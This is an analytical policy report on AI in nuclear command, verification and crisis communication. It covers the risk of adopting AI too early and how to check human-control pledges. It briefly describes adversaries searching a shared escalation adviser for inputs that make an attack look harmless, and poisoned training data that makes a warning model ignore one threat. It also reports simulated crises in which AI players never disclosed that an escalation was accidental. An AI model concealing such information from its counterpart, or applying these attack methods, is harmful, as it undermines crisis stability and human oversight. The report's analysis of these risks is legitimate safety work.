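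The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

The loss of inspections also weakens the case for AI in verification. Analysts who use software to estimate how many missiles a Russian base holds could once check the estimate against Russia's declarations and, before 2020, against what inspectors saw. They no longer can, and any errors will be harder to find as Russia changes its forces. RAND's third condition, justified confidence, therefore depends partly on the declarations and inspections that AI might seem to replace.

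A simpler step would be for each side to promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or nuclear command networks. This would at least protect the images that any monitoring software relies on. The Congressional Research Service mentions such a promise among the options experts have raised, but doubts whether Russia is willing to discuss them.

### Shared early warning

In January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The episode strengthened the argument for letting Russian and American officers watch for missiles together.

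Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers briefly sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched American warning data. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have staffed it around the clock, sharing information about missile and space launches that their warning systems had detected. If one side had seen something strange, its officers could have asked their counterparts about it in person.

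The center never opened. Officials first argued about whether the United States would pay Russian taxes on its equipment and who would be liable if something went wrong. Meanwhile, relations worsened, partly because the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. None of these obstacles was technical, so better software would not have removed them.

AI could make such a center more useful today by matching launches in the two countries' data, pointing out where the data differ, and checking both sets against the notices given beforehand. A difference might reveal a broken sensor on one side before a crisis.

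The value of shared early-warning data depends on who appears to have launched the missile. If the United States and Russia both detect a launch from a third country, neither has an obvious reason to lie, so their agreement is good evidence that the launch is real. If Russian satellites indicate an American attack, an American feed showing no launch would do little to reassure Russia, because an attacker would send the same feed. The feed would help most if Russia already had years of experience comparing it with its own data. Each side would also hesitate to share everything, because gaps in its data would reveal what its sensors miss.

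### Hotlines, translation and forged messages

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly messages traveled. It carried written text, not speech. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the receiver, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of a careless phrase. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

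Machine translation could give a leader a first translation of a message within seconds. It would be more valuable as a check on the human translator, especially if it showed several possible meanings instead of a single one. A program that always translated *sderzhivanie* as "deterrence" would hide the difference between the Russian and Western ideas. Translators could test the software on old diplomatic messages whose authors later explained what they meant, to see whether it marks the passages that people misread.

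The best protection against forged messages on the official channel is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, and it needs no AI. Software that looks for signs of forgery gives only a probability and is better suited to material outside the channel, such as a video in which a president seems to announce an attack. Even then, a call to the president's office over a secure line would be a more reliable check.

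CATALINK, a proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology in California, would extend the hotline idea to all nuclear-armed states. Leaders would exchange short, authenticated messages on simple devices, over a network designed to keep working after an attack has damaged ordinary communications. The designs would be open so that each government could inspect them for hidden weaknesses, since no state would trust a crisis device that a rival had built in secret. The Federation of American Scientists mentions CATALINK as an idea to build on for making communications more resilient, and puts such uses of AI at the opposite extreme from automated launch. AI might help route the messages, but the basic system could work without it.

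A communication channel, even one with faster translation, helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Giving the rival the algorithm

Geist and Lohn describe a "highly optimistic possibility" that they call radical transparency. A state would share with its adversary the algorithm that advises its own leaders on escalation. The adversary could run the algorithm to test which actions would lead it to recommend a forceful response. If the algorithm classified a naval exercise as harmless, for example, the adversary could hold the exercise without fear of setting off a war.

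The argument for sharing an escalation adviser with an adversary borrows a principle from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Geist and Lohn think the adviser's designers should likewise assume that an adversary will obtain it. The designers would then have to test it against deliberate attack anyway. If it passed, sharing it might do little harm, and Geist and Lohn think it could make miscalculation nearly impossible.

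They raise two objections themselves. The first is that the rival could act right up to the threshold. Suppose the adviser scores a rival's actions from 0 to 100 and recommends a military response above 70. A rival that wants to seize an island could run thousands of plans through the software and choose one that scores 69. Deterrence works partly because an aggressor cannot know exactly what it can get away with. The owner could reply that its leaders are free to ignore the adviser, but the more likely they are to do so, the less the rival can learn from the software.

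The second objection is that the rival could subvert the system. If the rival had a copy, its engineers could search unnoticed for inputs that make an attack look harmless. Withholding the software would make this search much harder but would not fully prevent subversion, because, as Geist and Lohn point out, attackers can sometimes fool a system they have never had access to.

The rival also has to believe that it holds the version in use. Convincing it is harder with language models than Geist and Lohn could have foreseen in 2018, because a deadline or a stated goal in the instructions can change a model's advice completely. A rival would need the instructions and the intelligence reports as well as the model, and no government is likely to hand over its intelligence. Two governments might more realistically give the same invented crises to their own AI advisers and compare the answers.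 They would learn where each system interprets the other country's behavior as hostile, without either government giving the other a copy of its model to attack. Nobody has publicly reported such a trial between nuclear rivals.

### RYaN, a computer that measured fear

The Soviet Union took the opposite approach with VRYAN, a computer program it used to assess a rival's intentions in secret. The program's biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. VRYAN was part of a larger intelligence effort, also known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for evidence. Officers in Western capitals watched for signs such as lights burning late in government offices, unusual blood drives and senior officials' movements.

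The computer program compared the two countries' strength using some 40,000 military, political and economic factors, according to a declassified American intelligence review from 1990. The United States always scored 100. Soviet officials felt reasonably safe if their own country scored 60 or more, but in 1984 it scored 45. A low score showed only that the Soviet Union was weaker, but officials took it as a sign of danger because they assumed that a stronger United States would be tempted to attack.

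The search for signs had a similar flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

Such evidence can mislead. Suppose lights burn late on 90 percent of the nights before an attack and on 80 percent of ordinary busy nights. Seeing them should raise the odds of an attack by only an eighth. But ten such signs, treated as independent, would more than triple the odds, even if a single budget dispute had caused them all.

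American reviewers concluded in 1990 that the danger in 1983 had been serious, but some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack that autumn. Either way, RYaN gave officials no good reason to feel safer. It failed RAND's test of justified confidence, and it searched harder for signs of war than for signs of peace.

Modern AI could repeat the mistake with much more data, or it could help avoid the mistake if its owners required it to list the evidence against an attack and tested it on years without one. A system that would have warned of an attack in most peaceful years is useless for judging intentions, no matter how many factors it weighs.

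Information about RYaN did more to reduce misunderstanding than RYaN itself did. Western governments learned from Gordievsky, a human source, that the Soviet fear was real. Ronald Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. An AI system that analyzed a rival's statements might offer similar insight, but officials would have to be willing to hear that their own side looked threatening.

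### What governments have tried

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that it reduced distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | In use since 1963 | Leaders have used them in crises, but nobody can measure the effect |
| Launch notifications | In use, by Russia's account | They explain a launch only if the notice reaches the warning crews |
| Inspections and data exchange | Lapsed between the United States and Russia | They accompanied large cuts but did not survive the war in Ukraine |
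| Joint early warning | Tried for a few weeks; the permanent center never opened | Too brief to judge |
| AI in verification | Partly in use, in test monitoring, image analysis and safeguards | Some gains in detection, none shown in trust |
| AI for crisis messages, and CATALINK | Proposed | None |
| Sharing an escalation adviser | Proposed | None |
| Computer assessment of intentions | Tried in RYaN | It fed fear |

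The best evidence on reducing distrust comes from measures that did not use AI. In 1986 American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, with help from the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), a firsthand account by three physicists, credits work from this period with helping to end the arms race. In 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and included inspections on each other's soil.

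The physicists are describing efforts close to their own, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted agreements, so it is hard to say how much the instruments contributed. The later history of New START suggests that verification also depends on prior trust. Its inspections and data exchanges worked for years, but Russia abandoned them when relations broke down over Ukraine. There is no evidence yet that AI can make two governments want an agreement, though it can make one easier to check once they do.

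## Setting limits on AI and checking that they hold

No treaty limits how the nine nuclear-armed states may use AI in nuclear command. Seven of them have stated publicly, in different words, that people will keep control. An official judging such a statement has to ask whether people will control only the order to launch, or also the warnings, summaries and options that lead to it.

### What "in the loop" means

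Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon system can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorized. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) adds that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations.

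In nuclear command, the phrase "human in the loop" has traditionally covered more than the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes people who check information from warning systems, deal with technical problems and decide whether to launch. A state could automate most of the checking and still truthfully say that a person makes the launch decision.

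Suppose that in a crisis, software combines satellite and radar data and reports a 95 percent chance that an attack has begun. Another program summarizes the intelligence for the president and leaves out a report that the rival's leaders are abroad on a state visit. Planning software drafts three options, all nuclear strikes. The president picks one, officers authenticate the order, and crews turn their keys. Nobody checked the evidence behind the decision, but a ban on automated launch would not have prevented the strike, because people chose it and carried it out.

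The Nuclear Threat Initiative also argues that if AI speeds up events so much that leaders have to rely on it to keep up, it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean.

### What seven states have promised

| Date | State | Promise or statement | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Not mentioned |
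| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan | Endorsed a summit document in Seoul that repeats the August 2022 wording | Yes |
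| November 16, 2024 | United States, China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| November 2025 | China | People take "ultimate responsibility," and relevant weapons systems stay under human control | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Not mentioned |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
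| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |

The August 2022 statement is one of the few that apply to the software in the example, because it includes the word "informing." But an officer who reads the software's estimate and passes it on counts as "involved," since the statement does not require the officer to look at anything else.

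The US wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the promise applied to "all actions critical to" informing the president, but the 2026 version omits that phrase. Having one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording, although there is no sign that officials intended to weaken the promise. Two months before the 2026 version, Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping to analyze and interpret large amounts of data. The promise and Correll's statement can both be true if people check the results, but neither explains how that checking is done.

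Presidents Biden and Xi promised less, but theirs is the only entry in the table that two nuclear rivals made together. Pakistan's position is less direct than the others. It has endorsed the Seoul document, said that it supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse that principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

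In December 2024 Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, since SIPRI found in October 2025 that governments had not made clear what they meant by these terms. According to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, negotiators in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons gave particular attention in 2025 to the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment," which Russia had already rejected.

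### What US law adds

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to block nuclear launches by autonomous AI. They said it would essentially turn the Pentagon's policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Congress later adopted a milder measure in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI must not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

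A positive action is something a person has to do, so an order that went ahead because nobody objected would violate the principle. That makes the law stricter than a promise to keep someone on the loop. But the principle covers only carrying out the president's decision, so it is narrower than the Pentagon's policy, which also covers informing that decision. The principle would not have applied to the fused warning or the incomplete summary in the example.

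### Votes at the United Nations

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution that Mexico proposed, demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and, as far as security allows, to tell other governments how they do it.

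A committee of the Assembly approved the text on November 6, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The six nuclear-armed opponents still voted no, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

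*Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports their reasons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose about them.

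The Western objection is accurate but limited. The resolution mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it could improve early warning. Still, its main demand is close to what the three Western states promised in 2022. The request to publish policies and explain how they work may be the larger difference, since nuclear-armed states rarely disclose anything about these systems.

In the same session, the United States also voted against a general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology." The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations press release. Britain, France and China neither opposed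 it nor abstained, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and most other states gave up nuclear weapons. Its 2026 review conference was another opportunity for a shared commitment, but it ended on May 22, after four weeks, without an agreed declaration, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026) reports that the conference president decided not to put the final draft to the members. This was the third review conference in a row to fail. Some states did restate promises in their national reports to the conference. The American and Russian promises of May 2026 come from these reports, and France's report recalled the 2022 statement.

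Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press those that have them. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 states committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

### Why software is hard to verify

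Limits on AI are harder to check than limits on missiles, which New START's inspectors could count because missiles are large and take a long time to build. Software is small and quick to copy, and a satellite image of a command center doesn't show whether the officers inside are using an AI model. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that other countries keep their nuclear weapons under human control. AI tools for checking arms treaties help little with this problem because they mostly look for physical objects and events.

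Software can also change overnight. Suppose inspectors visit a warning center and watch a program that forwards alerts only after an officer presses a key. The next day, an engineer changes one setting so that the program forwards each alert after 30 seconds unless the officer objects. This puts the officer on the loop instead of in it, without anyone having to move equipment.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On a second visit, they could detect a changed setting by comparing fingerprints, provided the setting was stored in the file and no one had changed it back. The fingerprint would not help them detect a different copy running in another building. Legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, and a warning system may need many updates as rivals build new missiles.

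Inspection would also reveal secrets. Anyone who could study a warning model closely enough to confirm the officer's role could also learn what its sensors miss and how to fool it. Even a government that was keeping its promise would have good reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

Even full access to the software would not be enough to verify human control, which also depends on how people behave. Inspectors can confirm that an officer has a button for rejecting an alert, but not that the officer would use it in a crisis.

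A country's own auditors can see much more of its systems than a rival can. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, GAO examined NORAD's warning computers and publicly criticized them. Auditors with security clearances could review an AI system's settings, update records and the results of crew drills. A rival would not see the secret parts of their report, but it could see whether the auditors were independent of the military and whether they ever found problems. This would give the rival only weak reassurance, though more than an unsupported promise would.

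### Tools that could change practice

A government can start with a fail-safe review, an independent, periodic check of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. This needs no cooperation from rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct new reviews that cover AI, because AI calls into question three assumptions that earlier reviews could rely on: that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgment is central to decisions.

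The first benefit of a review would be a list of where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including indirectly through conventional systems. Compiling it would take both AI developers and nuclear operators, because the developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many of the operators do not understand advanced AI. However, a secret review can make a country's own weapons safer without reassuring other countries.

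Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to deceive or corrupt a system, would be more effective if systems had to pass it before being fielded. In the Arms Control Association's 2025 article, Shanahan makes a strong case for applying the precautionary principle to nuclear uses of AI. Developers would then have to show that a system was safe enough, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous. This matters particularly for sabotage, which might stay hidden until a crisis. RSIS points out that corrupted training data could make a warning model ignore one specific threat.

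Shanahan also considers exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient." A rule on testing therefore has to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive. The cautious choice is not to use the system, or to use it only where there is time to correct its mistakes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to address accidents between rivals. It would be a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that helps prevent war by mistake without setting treaty limits. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep out of each other's way, signal dangerous maneuvers and not simulate attacks on each other. Their officers also met every year to review incidents. The new agreement would create a similar forum for sharing information about military systems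 that use machine learning, and could build on existing US–Chinese talks about incidents at sea.

If an American underwater drone lost its bearings and entered the waters near a Chinese submarine base, such an agreement would let American officers report the fault through a channel that both sides had practiced using. Chinese officers could then compare the report with the drone's track. In Payne's simulated crises, no AI player ever told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental, and a routine for reporting accidents would make such silence less likely.

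The agreement would cover behavior that the other side can often see, so nobody would have to inspect software. A government could still pass off a deliberate probe as an accident, but that excuse would become less believable each time. The main limitation is that outsiders can't see a fault inside a nuclear warning center, and the government running the center would be reluctant to admit it.

Dialogue could start with definitions. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. The association's director, Kimball (2026), doubts in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that talks among all five NPT nuclear powers would be the quickest route, because their forces and doctrines differ so much. Kimball wants the United States to begin separate talks with Russia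 and China at once. Horowitz mentions a possible agreement on human involvement in early warning, which would go beyond what Biden and Xi promised. A natural place to discuss it would be the dialogue on nuclear risks that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised in November 2026.

### Proposals to make human control operational

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 try to turn the principle into rules for equipment and procedures. In the words of Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), agreements must turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards." In his July speech, Kimball suggested the following:

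- States would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority.
- They would not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones during a nuclear war.
- They would report regularly to a standing international group of experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command.
- They would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

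Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks," which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The Federation of American Scientists' firebreaks apply instead to changes in an AI tool's role.

Physical disconnection is the easiest of these rules to audit, because an inspector can trace a cable. But it would not have helped in the example above, where people reported the software's conclusions to the president. The rule on targets restricts more but is harder to define. The United States already uses machine learning to sort images that its targeters rely on, so negotiators would have to agree on how to distinguish finding a target from selecting one.

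Giving up prompt retaliation would probably help most, since the president would have time to ask for the evidence. It would also be the hardest to get accepted, given the support for launch under attack.

### Whether the promises are worth much

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. Horowitz's reason is that leaders want to control any nuclear use and so avoid limiting their own options. If this is right, a state that promises human control gives up nothing it wanted, and the promise may even distract from more likely dangers. A SIPRI paper from March 2025 found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still focused on keeping a human in the loop.

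The argument is strong for states that trust their second-strike capability. It is weaker for a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimetr to delegate part of the launch decision. A state that credibly rules out automation may also give up a small advantage, because automation made a nuclear threat more effective in some of Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments.

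Supporters can point out that the promises have spread and lasted. Three states made the statement of August 2022, and by mid-2026 seven had made some form of promise. India and Russia published theirs within six months of the UN resolution that urged states to do so, although neither had voted for it and the timing may be a coincidence. The American promise remained in place after a change of president. RSIS also infers from the votes against the resolution that nuclear-armed states believe even non-binding texts will create expectations about their behavior.

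But little practical cooperation has followed. The original 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version omits it, according to Kimball. Horowitz says 60 countries have endorsed the published version. Kimball adds that American diplomacy on these principles has stalled under President Trump.

So far the skeptics have the better case. The promises mostly rule out something few governments wanted to do, and no public evidence shows that any state has changed a system because of them. Still, the promises give negotiators a starting point. The United States and China already agree that a person must decide to launch. If they also agreed that an officer must examine the satellite and radar readings separately before reporting an attack, they would be limiting a task their militaries might be tempted to automate.

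### Questions that show whether a limit is real

1. Does the limit cover only the launch order, or also the warnings, summaries and options that reach the person giving it?
2. What must that person do? Approving an action is a stronger safeguard than being able to stop it, and neither means much without separate evidence and time to look at it.
3. Does it apply to conventional systems whose output can reach nuclear commanders?
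4. Has the government ever changed, delayed or rejected a system because of it?
5. Who outside the unit that runs the software can check compliance, and do they check again after every significant update?
6. Is there anything a rival could observe, such as where weapons are based, how forces behave at sea or whether incident reports arrive?
7. Who can waive the limit in a crisis, and would anyone else find out?

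## Deciding which scenario is more likely, and where

Premature reliance prevails when governments adopt AI faster than it matures. A system is mature for a task when it makes fewer errors than the people who now do the task, including in a crisis and when an enemy is trying to fool it.

Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest periods would come immediately after AI gained a new capability, such as tracking launchers or advising on escalation. Geist and Lohn call this the "break-in period", when they expect errors and misunderstandings to be relatively likely. Later the AI would still make mistakes, but fewer than people would, and it would then be stabilizing. If the capability appears in peacetime, developers may have time to improve it before anyone uses it. These views are informed opinion from 2017.

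### An example of adopting too early

Suppose an AI system gets 8 percent of its judgments wrong when it first appears, and its error rate halves every two years. The team that does the job now gets 2 percent wrong. These numbers are invented. After *t* years, the AI's error rate is:

error rate = 8% × 2^(−*t*/2)

The AI's error rate falls to 4 percent after two years and matches the team's 2 percent after four. A government that hands the job to the AI after one year therefore accepts three years of added risk. If the job involves 100 judgments a year, the AI will make four or five more errors over those three years than the team would.

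| How fast the AI's error rate halves | When the government adopts it | Years of added risk | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | After one year | 3 | 4.6 |
| Every year | After one year | 1 | 0.9 |
| Every year | At once | 2 | 4.7 |

Faster progress helps a great deal if the adoption date stays the same, but the benefit disappears if the government responds by adopting the AI a year earlier.

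An early adopter would make up for the extra errors as the AI overtook the team, but not until about eight and a half years after the AI appeared. But in nuclear warning, later successes could not make up for an error that had started a war.

Errors caused by an adversary's deception may not fall as fast, because the adversary's methods improve too. If deception accounts for one of the original eight percentage points of error, and that point never falls, the AI matches the team after about 5.6 years instead of four. With two such points, the AI never matches the team.

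A real government would know only the AI's test results, and could conclude from them that the AI had overtaken the team when it was still years behind.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that very fast and very slow progress in AI could both make accidents less likely. Fast progress might solve the safety problems sooner, while slow progress would convince armed forces that the technology was not ready. He thinks the risk is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it while it still has serious safety problems.

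### What pulls adoption forward

A government may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear could lead a state to automate nuclear command so it can retaliate faster. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have supported automation, arguing that the country needs its own version of Dead Hand.

The speed of conventional war could have a similar effect. If AI helps an enemy plan and strike faster, leaders may worry that they will lose before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could encourage launch on warning, or pre-delegation, in which leaders authorize officers in advance to launch. He also sees a reason for doubt, because nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces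 share command networks, because an attack on one could disable the other.

Rivalry adds pressure to deploy AI quickly even when nobody expects an attack soon. Zatsepina describes a security dilemma in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and each fears falling behind in AI. A government might rush a system into service to match a rival's, even if the rival's system does not work.

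Geist and Lohn warned that AI's success at everyday tasks, such as choosing a driving route, could also create unfounded confidence in its use for nuclear matters. Some of RAND's participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it. Geist and Lohn thought the difference was generational, though they had only anecdotal evidence.

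### What holds adoption back

Leaders do not like to give up control over nuclear weapons, and armed forces test their systems rigorously. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations.

These restraints are strongest against automated launch, so premature reliance is more likely to begin with AI that advises leaders or warns of attack than with AI that can launch missiles. The restraints also depend on having time, and a government that is losing a war may not have enough.

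### Which states are likelier to take the risk

Horowitz expects states that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike. Perimetr therefore fits the prediction only if that trust also depends on leaders and communications surviving the attack.

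The prediction is hard to test because outsiders often infer a government's confidence from its behavior. If analysts treat every risky system as a sign of fear and every cautious decision as a sign of confidence, no evidence could count against the prediction. In a fair test, analysts would first judge each state's confidence from its forces and official statements, and then look at its use of AI.

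Fear can also lead a state to safer choices, such as building more launchers or hiding them better. Horowitz notes that even an uncrewed nuclear submarine might help, since a country with few weapons could keep it at sea for months and be more confident that it could retaliate. But no crew would be on board to notice a mistake.

Autocrats often distrust their own armed forces. Horowitz suggests that they may use AI to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order, and so accept more risk. But an autocrat who doesn't trust officers may not trust programmers either, and Horowitz acknowledges that such leaders may at first be reluctant to give power to machines. The historical evidence is also mixed, since the Soviet leadership reportedly considered a fully automatic system but chose one that kept an officer in the loop. Type of government is therefore a weaker guide than a state's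 fear of losing its ability to strike back.

**Managing accidents.** Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it. For example, in the "flash crash" of 2010, which Schwartz and Horowitz mention, automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within minutes.

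If the theory is right, adding AI to nuclear command raises the risk of an accident even when each part works well. The opposing view is that good planning and trained operators can keep the risk manageable. Horowitz points out that choosing between these views depends partly on whether one thinks luck or skill prevented an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War.

NORAD's false alarm of June 1980 offers some support for both. The test messages that falsely reported an attack were a safety measure, and Perrow's theory predicts this kind of surprise. But officers stopped the error from spreading because they had separate sensor data and a few minutes to look at it. Software that sends its conclusions directly to other machines could remove that protection.

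### Why stability needs a partner

The stability scenario requires more than mature technology. RAND's conditions include equivalent intelligence for all sides and benign intentions, and neither comes from better software. Zatsepina adds that the proposed stabilizing uses of AI assume transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, conditions "seldom met in practice." She concludes that under current conditions, more AI does not mean more stability.

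A single state can bring about premature reliance by acting on its own system's false warning, but reducing distrust takes at least two, because one government has to offer reassurance and another has to believe it. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently had a 5 percent chance of relying on AI too early, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 37 percent. If two rivals each independently had a 50 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that both would do so would be only 25 percent.

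These numbers are also invented, and real governments influence one another. That influence could help, since an offer from one side can make the other more willing to cooperate. A state can also lower the risk on its own, for example by making its forces easier to protect so that it has less need to launch quickly. A rival's mistakes would then be less likely to start a war, though this would not create trust.

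### The United States and Russia

Both countries have large arsenals, so both should be cautious under Horowitz's first condition. Russia is the harder case because its leaders worry about American conventional strength and the survival of their own missiles. Geist and Lohn report that the silo for Russia's Sarmat missile would probably not survive an attack without a defensive system called Mozyr, which is meant to make incoming warheads explode a short distance away. Horowitz connects Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers with its sense that its conventional forces are weaker.

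The expiry of New START made the stability scenario less likely, because each government now has to rely more on its own intelligence and on any software that interprets it.

Premature reliance is more likely than strategic stability, and more likely to begin in Russia than in the United States. Russia has said that human judgment is decisive in nuclear matters, so premature reliance would most plausibly begin with a warning system or a weapon that can navigate alone. Russia discloses too little about its systems for much confidence in this assessment.

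### The United States and China

China is expanding its arsenal while building a new warning system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. More warheads could make China's leaders more confident in their second strike and so less tempted by risky automation. But Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a Chinese government paper from November 2025 that calls for better early warning and "rapid response." She also cites an American-commissioned study that found orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go directly from the top military command to the launch units.

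China may therefore be entering the break-in period that worried RAND's participants. Its officers would be learning to use new satellites and radars, possibly with AI to interpret the data, and they would have fewer years of experience with false alarms than American officers have had.

The best recent evidence for the stability scenario also comes from relations between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

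After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he describes it, the understanding goes beyond the Biden–Xi promise because it also covers conventional operations. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

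Chinese experts are divided about AI. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University arguing that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information. Other Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken deterrence and speed up escalation. Both concerns give China reasons to talk. Of the four relationships compared here, this one has the best chance of moving toward stability, though premature reliance during China's military expansion is still the more immediate danger.

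### India and Pakistan

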